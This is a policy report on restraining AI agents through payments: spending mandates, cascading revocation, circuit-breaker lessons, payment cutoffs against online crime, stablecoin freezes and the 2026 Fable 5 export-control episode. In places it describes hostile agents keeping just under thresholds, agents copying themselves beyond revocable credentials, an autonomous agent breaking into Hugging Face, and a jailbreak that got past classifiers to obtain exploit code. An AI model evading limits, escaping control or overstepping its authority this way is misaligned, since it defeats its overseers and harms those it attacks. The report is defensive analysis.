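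AP2 also has a form of pause-and-confirm. If a merchant or payment firm can't tell whether a purchase satisfies the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase in person. Mandates can also expire, which withdraws the agent's authority even if nobody has noticed a problem. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends giving an open mandate the shortest life that still lets the agent finish its task, and sample mandates in the documentation last for one hour.

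Methods for cancelling a mandate before it expires are less well developed. AP2 advises that the shopping agent give users a way to manage their active mandates, but it does not set out a procedure for a bank to cancel one and tell every other firm. Asking the agent's own provider to handle cancellation works for a customer who has changed her mind, but it is a weak safeguard if the provider's system is causing the problem.

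A budget also applies only to the mandate that contains it. If a user signs ten mandates with budgets of £300 each, the agent can spend £3,000, and AP2 has no limit that covers the total. A bank could set an overall limit for its own card, but it would not see what the agent spent from accounts elsewhere.

Mastercard's system is similar. In March 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a user has authorised. Mastercard developed it with Google and planned to build it into Agent Pay. A merchant can use the record to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. In the draft documentation, the credential that an agent signs for a particular purchase lasts about five minutes, so a thief would have little time to use a stolen one.

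Limits of this kind ignore what is happening elsewhere when the agent pays. An individual proposal submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, identifies this as a gap in Verifiable Intent. An agent's authority could still be valid an hour after a regulator had declared an emergency. To enforce the regulator's decision, payment firms would need to check a live list of restrictions as well as the user's instructions.

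Visa relies more on supervising the companies that provide agents. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from the American law firm Goodwin, Visa requires these companies to register with the network, verify each user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep detailed records. Visa's merchant tools include spending limits. The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* describes a pilot of a product that would offer such controls for other networks' cards too. According to the developer guide on Bank of America's website, the agent's software sends the request to cancel a purchase instruction. A malfunctioning agent might never send it, so Visa or the bank would have to block the token instead.

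Goodwin advises agent providers to add a pause for confirmation when a merchant or amount is unusual. It also recommends letting users narrow an agent's authority as well as withdraw it, with the change taking effect before the next transaction. The pause and the narrower authority would add options between letting an agent pay freely and cutting it off.

American law may discourage providers from delaying or holding payments. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, warn that a platform able to pause or redirect customers' payments may count as a money transmitter, even if it built that power to prevent fraud. It would then need a licence in every state where it operates. A platform that only carries out payments the user has authorised is less likely to need one, so a start-up has a reason to leave those controls out of its product.

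Existing controls are therefore strongest where the user sets a limit in advance to protect their own money. Such limits help when an agent makes mistakes or is tricked, but they do little when the user wants the agent to do harm, because that user will set high limits. Restraining such an agent requires a bank, network or public authority to impose tighter limits than the user asked for, and the published specifications offer much less support for this.

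### Cancelling authority that an agent has passed on

An agent can split a job among other agents and give each of them part of its authority. Stopping the first agent may then leave the others running. AP2's current version does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each agent and link it to a person or company responsible for it. The agent's credentials would derive from its registration, and its sub-agents' credentials would derive from its own. Revoking the agent's authority would invalidate every credential further down the chain, without a separate instruction for each. Software at businesses that deal with these agents would then refuse them. The trigger for revocation could be a breach of contract, an order from the owner or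 a decision by an authority with the power to bind the parties.

Suppose a hotel's AI purchasing agent divides a £5,000 budget among five sub-agents, which buy food, linen and other supplies. If the linen agent starts ordering from a fake supplier, the hotel can cancel that agent's authority alone. If somebody has hijacked the purchasing agent, cancelling its authority stops all five sub-agents at once, which is much faster than finding them one by one. However, this also stops the food agent, even if its orders were legitimate. The hotel has to work out how far up the chain the problem began before it can tell how much to cancel.

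Blycha and colleagues allow for milder responses than revoking an agent's authority. Where revocation would cause a significant loss, the system could narrow the agent's scope instead. Contracts could also give the owner time to fix a problem before revocation takes effect. This delay suits a late delivery better than a hijacking, where it would give the attacker more time.

The cascade reaches only credentials derived from the revoked one. If an agent copies itself outside the system, the copy has no such credential to cancel. Businesses that use AULA would refuse to deal with it, but others might not. Revocation also takes time to reach every participant. In the meantime, under long-standing principles of agency law, the owner can remain bound by a deal with somebody who acted in good faith and did not know that the agent had lost its authority. AULA could limit the period in dispute by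 recording when each business received notice. Legislators would have to change the law for a registry entry to count as notice to everybody else. The design remains a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list testing it in practice among their open questions.

### Why a cheap first step helps

When dangerous agents are rare, even a good detector will flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 agents in a population of 1,000,000 are dangerous, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless agents, or about 5,000. Fewer than one in fifty of the roughly 5,095 flagged agents would be dangerous.

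Suppose that suspending an agent costs its owner £200 and a temporary spending cap costs £5. Suppose also that reviewing the flagged agents clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones and none of the dangerous ones. That leaves 250 harmless agents and 95 dangerous ones to suspend.

| Response | Calculation | Cost to owners |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend every flagged agent | 5,095 × £200 | £1,019,000 |
| Cap every flagged agent | 5,095 × £5 | £25,475 |
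| Cap every flagged agent, review, then suspend the remaining 345 | £25,475 + (345 × £200) | £94,475 |
| Cap all agents, flagged or not | 1,000,000 × £5 | £5,000,000 |

Capping agents first and suspending them later ends with the same 95 dangerous agents suspended, at less than a tenth of the cost to owners. The saving comes from using suspension, the more expensive measure, only after someone has looked more closely, and it doesn't require a better detector.

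That comparison leaves out the cost of the review and any harm that dangerous agents do while they are only capped. The staged response saves owners about £925,000, but a review costing more than about £181 per flagged agent would use up that saving. A quick look at recent purchases would cost far less than that, but a proper investigation of a complicated agent might not. Even if the review were free, the staged response would be worse overall if each dangerous agent did more than about £9,700 of additional harm under the cap. A low cap makes that unlikely for an agent that steals small sums, but immediate suspension is better for an agent that could do something terrible with a single cheap purchase.

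Capping every agent, shown in the last row of the table, is the mildest measure for each owner but by far the most expensive in total. It reaches the five dangerous agents that the detector missed, but at an extra cost of almost £1 million for each of them. A permanent limit set well above an agent's normal spending costs most owners close to nothing, but it stops only large payments.

Human reviewers would also struggle to keep up with the cases if the population grew. Breeden doubts that a person could stay involved in every action agents take. Software might then have to apply the cap and clear the obvious false positives, while people decided on suspensions. In the example, that would reduce the number of cases people handle from 5,095 to 345.

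### What automatic limits did in stock markets

Stock exchanges and trading firms have for years used limits that take effect before people can react. These limits have a mixed record, and their failures are at least as useful to study as their successes.

A $2 million account limit did not stop Knight Capital, an American trading firm, from losing more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. On 1 August 2012, the firm put new software into use on only seven of eight servers, and incoming orders reactivated obsolete code on the eighth. The system sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight traded some 397 million shares. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, the limit applied to the account in which the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control connected it to the firm's overall exposure.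 While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

A spending cap for AI agents could fail in the same way if nobody enforced it against total spending. AP2's separate budgets allow this, since an agent could comply with every mandate and still spend far more in total than its owner intended. Knight's staff also had to diagnose the fault while the firm was still losing money. An automatic pause would have given them time to do so.

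On 24 August 2015, American exchanges had the opposite problem, because too many limits acted at once. Their rules halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. That day, exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share). With many shares halted, traders could not easily work out what the funds were worth, and some of those who normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of its shares stopped trading. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 index briefly fell by 26 per cent, although the index fell by only about 5 per cent.

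Each halt was narrow and short, but together they disrupted prices across the market. Suspensions of AI agents could interact similarly. If a bank pauses one firm's selling agent, the customers' purchasing agents may turn to unfamiliar suppliers, and those purchases may look suspicious enough to trigger further suspensions. Each bank would be acting sensibly on its own customers, but none would see the full chain of suspensions.

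China had a worse experience with a new circuit breaker in January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if the index moved by 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first day the rule applied, the index fell by 5 per cent, and after the 15-minute pause it took only about six minutes to reach 7 per cent. On 7 January, the market closed for the day after less than 15 minutes of actual trading. Regulators withdrew the mechanism that evening, after four trading days.

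The two thresholds were very close together, and crossing the second had much more serious consequences. Once the first pause ended, anyone who feared being unable to sell until the next day had reason to sell immediately. Economists call this pull towards a threshold the magnet effect. China's securities regulator gave it as one reason for abandoning the circuit breaker.

American exchanges space their thresholds more widely for the market as a whole. They pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, pause again at 13 per cent, and close for the day at 20 per cent. As the pandemic spread, the index reached the first threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. It did not reach the second, though it closed 12 per cent down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Nobody can observe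 how those days would have gone without the halts, and the Federal Reserve was also taking emergency action that month.

Research on the magnet effect is mixed. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory that traders who expect a halt may trade earlier and so make the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which volatility rises as the market nears the threshold. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan's daily price limits in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* and found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. However, Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no such effect on the Spanish exchange, where a share that hits its limit goes into a short auction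 and then resumes trading. A threshold seems to attract less selling when crossing it interrupts trading for only a few minutes.

An AI agent's first threshold is better set well below the one that leads to suspension, with a mild and brief consequence. An owner who expects an agent to lose its account at £1,000 may rush through purchases as the total approaches that figure. If reaching £1,000 only triggers a request to confirm the next payment, the owner has little reason to hurry. A hostile agent would instead stay just below the threshold. Money launderers do this when they split large deposits to avoid reporting rules, and the remedy is to count an agent's payments together instead of one at a time.

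Stock markets are also easier to monitor because everyone can see the index. No comparable number measures how dangerous AI agents are becoming, so whoever sets a threshold for them must choose something to count, such as total spending or the share of payments that banks flag. A poorly chosen measure could trigger a pause during a busy shopping weekend and miss a slow, well-hidden theft.

Financial markets may soon need limits designed for AI. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden noted that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but she thought that could change quickly. If many agents responded to an event in the same way, they could make a fall in prices steeper. The Bank of England is working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features lead agents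 to herd like this. Breeden suggested that this work could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or a kill switch, which would curb or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI models set off a crash.

She raised this as a question and did not propose a rule. Limiting trading would have quite different drawbacks from stopping it, as would halting everyone rather than only the AI agents. A general halt doesn't require exchanges to identify agents, but it also stops every investor who is doing nothing wrong. Halting only agents would be narrower, provided exchanges could tell which orders came from them. It could also backfire if agents had been doing much of the buying, because sellers would suddenly have fewer buyers in a falling market.

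## Would cutting off money stop a harmful AI system?

Payment restrictions can be proportionate only if they reduce the danger, so the case for them depends on Denton's claim that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale". He gives no data to support this, but he writes that enforcement need not be perfect, as long as payment networks are centralised enough to make unwanted behaviour harder. Banks enforce sanctions and money-laundering rules on the same basis.

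The best evidence on whether cutting off money works comes from online crime. From 2010, overlapping teams of American computer scientists bought goods and services from spammers, counterfeiters and hackers, traced the payments, and recorded what happened when payment firms stopped serving the sellers.

### Three banks behind most of the spam

Most spammers who advertised pills, fake watches or pirated software worked on commission for an affiliate programme. The programme ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. It needed web addresses, servers, suppliers and a bank that would accept card payments on its behalf. In their 2011 study *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues set out to find which of these would be hardest to replace.

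The researchers collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam, identified the programme behind each shop, and placed more than 100 orders. They traced the payments for 76 purchases to just 13 banks. After weighting each programme by the volume of spam that advertised it, they found that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95 per cent of the advertised goods. This figure depends on all of a programme's shops using the same bank, which the test purchases confirmed with two exceptions.

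Web address registration was concentrated too, with one company having registered almost 40 per cent of the addresses. But a spammer could buy a new address for less than a dollar and easily switch to another registration company, whereas Levchenko and colleagues could not find anybody who would supply a working card account in under five days. A bank, a card network and usually a payment processor all had to check the new customer, and few banks wanted such customers. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study and saw many programmes change banks, but they found only one bank they had not already seen.

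Denton's list of what makes finance a good point of control includes concentration but leaves out how quickly a user can find a replacement. The spam study suggests that this speed matters at least as much.

### What happened when the accounts closed

In 2010, brand owners and card networks agreed on a faster way to complain about counterfeiters. A brand owner buys a fake product and reports it, and the network identifies the seller's bank and tells it to act or face fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues measured the results in *Priceless* (2012). They followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling counterfeit software, and completed 429 test orders. They also obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints, so they could compare accounts that had drawn a complaint with accounts that had stopped working for other reasons.

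Nearly every account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what the researchers found when they next tried to buy from the same programme.

| Next purchase | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through another account at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
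| Never succeeded again | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Most complaints led the programme to change banks. Pharmacy programmes that drew complaints were no more likely to stop taking orders than those that drew none. Software programmes with complaints were about twice as likely to stop as those without, although the 38 per cent figure represents only six accounts.

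The collapse in software sales was larger than the table suggests. From November 2011, one big software company complained about every programme it could find, and then about each new account those programmes opened. Banks that specialised in risky customers lost interest, because any new account would soon bring them trouble too. One programme told its sellers that it was closing while it looked for another bank. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed, though at least two had survived. The complaints may not have caused the whole collapse, because a Latvian bank that several programmes used failed at about the same time for unrelated reasons.

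The pharmacies held out better, which McCoy and colleagues attribute to a bigger, more profitable and more sophisticated trade, and to complaints that covered less of it. Even so, some programmes closed and others lost orders. Banks commonly kept back a tenth of a risky seller's revenue for several months to cover refunds. A test purchase that might have cost a few tens of dollars could therefore lead to a seller losing both its account and the money held back, which in many cases exceeded $1 million.

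The sellers adapted to the pressure, and some of their defences also drove away genuine customers. McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts "here and there" raises a seller's costs, but that putting the seller out of business takes relentless follow-up against every programme. Igor Gusev, founder of one of the largest pharmacy programmes, had told KrebsOnSecurity in 2011 that concerted pressure on the banks would end the trade within two years.

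Financial pressure is hard to sustain across borders. The Los Angeles Times (2015) found that at least three prominent Chinese banks were havens for counterfeiters, because China and Western countries cooperated so little on legal matters. In 2018, *Bullet-Proof Payment Processing* used secret shoppers to buy counterfeit goods online and trace the accounts behind them. McCoy, a co-author, described firms that specialised in setting up accounts for counterfeiters and tried to identify and block the researchers' purchases. "Anything you try - they adapt to," he said, according to APWG's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*. He still considered payments the most efficient target, because a new website costs almost nothing, while a new bank account takes considerable money and work.

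### PayPal and the attack-for-hire services

Attack-for-hire services, also called booters, flood other people's websites or game servers with traffic to knock them offline. Customers pay for a subscription, typically $10 to $300. Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, monitored 23 booters for about six weeks in 2014. They then began reporting the booters' accounts to PayPal, which investigated and restricted them.

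Before the reports, 70 to 80 per cent of the services could take PayPal payments on a typical day. The share fell to about half within a day or two and later ranged between 10 and 30 per cent. The average lifetime of an account fell from about eight days to three or four. Seven of the 23 services shut down. Most of the others added or switched to other payment methods, such as Bitcoin.

Bitcoin was a poor substitute for PayPal at the time. Researchers used records from three services to compare what share of the people who signed up went on to pay. It was 15 and 23 per cent at the two that took PayPal, and under 2 per cent at the third, which took only Bitcoin. Of the third service's 225 support requests, 42 came from people who wanted to use PayPal. Other factors may explain the gap, since the third service was famous and had probably attracted curious visitors, and its records covered only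 two weeks. But many services also kept opening new PayPal accounts after losing the money in their old ones, which they would have had little reason to do if Bitcoin had worked as well.

The study had no comparison group. Its 23 services had relied on PayPal fairly steadily, so the effect on the whole trade may have been smaller. The study measured payments and closures, which are only a guide to how many attacks the intervention prevented, because customers of a service that closed could have gone to one that stayed open.

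### What carries over to AI agents

The evidence applies almost unchanged to people who use AI agents to make money illegally. A fake shop needs customers' money whether a person or an agent runs it, and its bank can close the account without knowing which. But if agents can open shops faster than people can, follow-up against new shops will also have to be faster.

The lesson from spam applies much less well to an AI system that is dangerous for reasons other than profit. Spammers wanted revenue, so a programme that could no longer collect it had no reason to continue. An agent usually needs money only as a means to something else. If it is carrying out a harmful instruction, or pursuing an aim that nobody gave it, it would not stop because the work had become unprofitable. It would have to find another way to get what it needed, or do without.

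The payments also run in the opposite direction, since a counterfeiter receives money and an agent that buys things spends it. The counterfeiter needs one of the few banks willing to serve risky sellers, while the agent can use an ordinary card from any of thousands of banks. The agent may need only one payment to go through, whereas the seller needs an account that works month after month. Investigators could find spammers by shopping because spammers had to let customers find them, but an agent trying to do harm has no need to advertise.

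The sellers depended on customers who preferred to pay by card or PayPal, a weakness that an agent might not share. Many people who wanted pills or game attacks gave up when the seller accepted only Bitcoin. The awkwardness of using cryptocurrency would not deter software, but an agent could spend it only with people and firms that accept it.

One finding does support Denton. Payment accounts are slow to replace when someone has to check the customer's identity, and an AI agent needs a person or company to pass that check for it. A closed account might therefore be harder to replace for an agent acting against its owner's wishes than it was for the spammers, but it would be no harder for an agent with a willing human accomplice.

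### Harm that costs nothing

Money is only one way for an AI system to get the workers, computers and publicity that Denton imagines it buying. The developer or user usually pays for the computers an agent runs on, so an agent with no money of its own may still have access to a great deal of computing power.

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as driven from end to end by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI's published account (2026) describes no purchase, so a bank or card network would have had nothing to block.

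That is a counterexample to Denton's claim if acting "at a meaningful scale" includes causing serious harm. If he means only buying, hiring and trading, the claim is close to true by definition. He limits the claim to today's economic system, but breaking into a company's computers does not depend on the economic system. The effect of a payment ban depends on the part money plays in the harm.

| Harmful activity | What money does | Likely effect of a payment ban |
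|---|---|---|
| Making purchases the owner did not want | The loss of money is the harm | Nearly complete, for the accounts it covers |
| Running a fraudulent shop | It is the reason for the activity | Strong, if payment firms keep up the pressure |
| Running extra copies of the agent | It pays for rented computers, one of several sources | Partial |
| Influencing public opinion | It buys advertising, though posting is often free | Partial |
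| Breaking into computer systems | Little or nothing | Close to none |

The activities near the top of the table are mostly familiar kinds of fraud and error. The ones that most worry AI safety researchers tend to be further down, where a payment ban has the least effect.

In the earlier hypothetical comparison, suspending an AI system's payments was better than pausing the whole model only if a dangerous system without money would do less than 14 per cent of its full harm. Suppose now that 60 per cent of the harm depends on payments and that a ban stops four-fifths of those payments. The ban prevents 48 per cent of the harm and leaves 52 per cent, far above the threshold. Even if all the harm depended on payments, 20 per cent would remain, which is still above the threshold.

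A ban like that could still be worth imposing. With the earlier figures, it would reduce the expected harm by 24 units and cost 3. Pausing the model would prevent all 50 units and cost 10, so it is better if somebody can do it. Payment restrictions make more sense when nobody can pause the model, such as when its user runs a copy on private machines, or alongside a pause that may have missed some copies.

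### Does cryptocurrency provide a way around?

An agent can control a cryptocurrency wallet without a bank's permission, but to buy anything priced in ordinary money, it would usually have to convert its cryptocurrency through an exchange. Denton proposes monitoring these exchanges. He expects even decentralised financial networks to develop hubs over time, and names exchanges and stablecoin issuers as likely hubs.

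A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer can normally freeze tokens in anyone's wallet, even after they have changed hands many times, whereas a bank can block only its own customers' accounts.

Issuers use this power on a large scale. Tether's token, USDT, had more than $180 billion in circulation, according to *Tether Has Frozen $4.2B In USDT Over Crime Links*. In April 2026, Tether froze $344 million in two wallets at once after American authorities shared information with it. yyctrader reports in *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement* that this brought the total it had frozen to more than $4.4 billion worldwide, including over $2.1 billion in cooperation with American authorities. ForkLog cites an estimate by the analytics firm Elliptic that issuers, mainly Tether and its competitor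 Circle, had blacklisted about 5,700 wallets by the end of 2025.

Tether can easily lift a freeze but seldom does, so the technical ability to reverse a restriction is a poor guide to how often it will be used. According to a count by the security firm BlockSec, reported by Unlock Blockchain, Tether blacklisted 4,163 addresses in 2025, holding about $1.26 billion. It later destroyed about $698 million of those tokens, more than half, and took only 3.6 per cent of the addresses off the list. The low figure may mean that Tether rarely froze the wrong wallet, or that owners of wrongly frozen wallets had no good way to complain.

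American law is moving from relying on stablecoin issuers to cooperate to requiring them to do so. The GENIUS Act, which sets federal rules for stablecoins, became law in July 2025 and takes effect on 18 January 2027. In October 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued its main rules for the issuers it supervises, but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*. Two Treasury agencies had proposed one in April. It would require issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions, and to obey lawful orders to seize or destroy tokens, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) still described those standards as proposed in early November. They would take effect 12 months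 after the final rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, so on that timetable they cannot bind issuers before late 2027.

Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explain that the proposed duty to block and freeze would cover the secondary market, where people who are not the issuer's customers trade tokens with one another. The proposed duties to check customers and report suspicious activity would generally cover only the issuer's own customers. An issuer could therefore freeze an AI agent's wallet without having been required to find out that an agent controlled it. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the issuer would have the power to exclude but little of the power to watch.

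Someone else would have to identify an AI system's wallet before the issuer could cut it off. According to Mondaq, the proposal would require issuers to act only if the token or wallet can be identified with "reasonable particularity". An order listing specific addresses would probably meet that standard, but an order to freeze every wallet controlled by an AI agent probably would not. Denton's register of agents' wallets would help identify the wallets of agents whose owners had signed up.

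Bitcoin and other decentralised cryptocurrencies have no issuer to receive the order, so for them Denton's argument depends entirely on the exchanges and on suppliers refusing to accept the currency directly. If enough cloud companies and freelancers took cryptocurrency and spent it without converting it, an agent could buy what it needed without using an exchange. Activity might also move abroad. Asianet Newsable's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules* reports that Coinbase, an American exchange with an obvious interest in lighter rules, warned the Treasury in October 2026 that unclear treatment of foreign stablecoins could push some cross-border payments to intermediaries outside the Treasury's reach.

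### How a chokepoint wears out

Every use of a chokepoint gives the people who depend on it a reason to look for an alternative. The attack-for-hire services turned to Bitcoin within weeks, although it worked badly for them. Governments and large firms take longer, but they have the money to build alternatives that work.

Europe's reaction to American power over technology is the clearest recent example. In June 2026 the European Commission presented a technology sovereignty package, and its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes the main proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud and AI services into four levels. The lowest requires computers located in the European Union, and the highest requires control of the whole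 supply chain, free of interference from other countries. Public bodies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, which would sometimes mean replacing an American service with a European one.

Chavez links the package to fears that American actions had reinforced. After the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost his Microsoft email account. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure, so it had no restriction to lift, but the bank still closed. In June the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, but later reversed the order.

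Chavez argues that each visible cutoff gives allies another reason to replace American technology, and that some may turn to China's. If allies switch, the United States will have less to cut off next time. Even a reversible restriction can have a lasting effect on whoever imposes it, because customers who get their access back may still decide not to rely on it again.

But leaving is hard. Chavez himself thinks the European plan could take years and cost billions of euros for an uncertain return, because a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software or models. After the June order, leaders in the G7 group of large economies reportedly discussed a channel through which trusted allies could regain access, which suggests they wanted the American models more than independence from them. The European act is still a proposal. It shows that cutoffs give governments a motive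 to leave, but nobody will be able to tell for years how far they got.

AI agents could switch payment systems faster than a continent could switch cloud services, because the habits and systems around agent payments are still new. If banks and card networks often block agents, developers have reason to make stablecoins or a foreign payment network the default. Honest developers would probably switch first, since they lose the most from interruptions. The agents that stayed on the card networks would be easy to monitor, but they might include fewer of the dangerous ones.

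Suppose that each time an authority suspends all agents' payments, 5 per cent of the remaining payments move permanently to channels it cannot control. After ten suspensions, it could control only about 60 per cent of the original payments. But suspending a single agent that had clearly gone wrong would probably drive away almost nobody, and might reassure other users.

This weakens the argument that restrictions should be used early because they are easy to lift. That argument covers the harm a mistaken suspension does to the agent's owner but not the loss of future control, which is small for a narrow restriction and could be large for a broad one. If an authority has suspended every agent several times on weak evidence, the agents it most needs to stop may be paying some other way by the time the evidence is strong.

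## What happened when AI systems were cut off in 2026?

On 12 June 2026, an order from the US Department of Commerce led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models from every customer. Four months later, several large American banks announced that AI agents from outside companies could not log in to customers' accounts. The government named two models, while the banks set private rules for a whole class of agents. The June order was an export control, not a payment measure, but it relied on the same kind of power, because one company could switch off a service that many people used.

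### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on sale to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive computer security work.

At 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models late that evening.

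The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export control law as its most likely legal basis. The law allows the Commerce Department to inform a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. People in the trade call this an "is-informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, used that term when members of Congress asked him about the order.

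The department had sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A manufacturer can comply with such a letter by dropping a single customer, but this one applied to most of the world's population. Chavez notes that the government had never before used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market.

Anthropic could not obey the order by cutting off only foreign customers, because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address shows roughly where a customer lives, but not their nationality. Blocking every other country would still have left foreigners in the United States with access. So Anthropic cut off everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover.

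A card network would face the same problem if it had to block agents running on one faulty model but its payment data did not identify the model.

### The jailbreak behind the order

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government learned of their report and acted on it.

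The seriousness of the jailbreak depends on what it gave access to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check requests to Fable 5 and block those that look dangerous. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone can therefore get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic argues that the Amazon researchers did just this, because the work they obtained was routine for people who defend computer systems.

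To support this, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, attackers could still get nearly all the same help elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

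Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government published no evidence that outsiders could check it against. Kessler said only that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks". Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined its safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Officials still had some reason to worry on 12 June. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. One jailbreak might have been the first sign of a way to reach all of those abilities. That could justify a short suspension while engineers found out how many of them the jailbreak exposed.

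This justifies a brief pause much better than a ban on foreigners. Nationality had almost nothing to do with the danger, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as easily and most foreign users had no wish to attack anybody. The department restricted access by nationality because export law works that way.

A milder measure might have been enough. Anthropic could perhaps have set its classifiers to refuse all requests about software vulnerabilities until it had a more precise fix, while people kept using Fable 5 for everything else. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether officials considered this. The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily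 somebody could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.

### How access came back

The first users to regain access were a set of American organisations that the government approved for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Mythos 5 came back before the model with more safeguards, presumably because officials could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, and the company promised to restore it on other firms' clouds as quickly as possible. Anthropic was still discussing with the government which other partners, at home and abroad, could have Mythos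 5. That may be why, in mid-July, S&P Global (2026) described the restriction as "partially reversed".

Reaching an agreement with the government took 18 days. Anthropic then needed about a day to restore Fable 5, so negotiation accounted for almost all of the cutoff's length.

Fable 5 also came back with a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases. But the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 model answers those instead. A programmer who had never tried to misuse Fable 5 would therefore find it a little less useful than before the order.

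On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced four undertakings:

- It will give government evaluators early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and tell officials about them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary standard for testing advanced models.

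Anthropic describes these as partly a continuation of earlier work and does not say that the department required them in exchange for lifting the order. They continue even though the order has been lifted.

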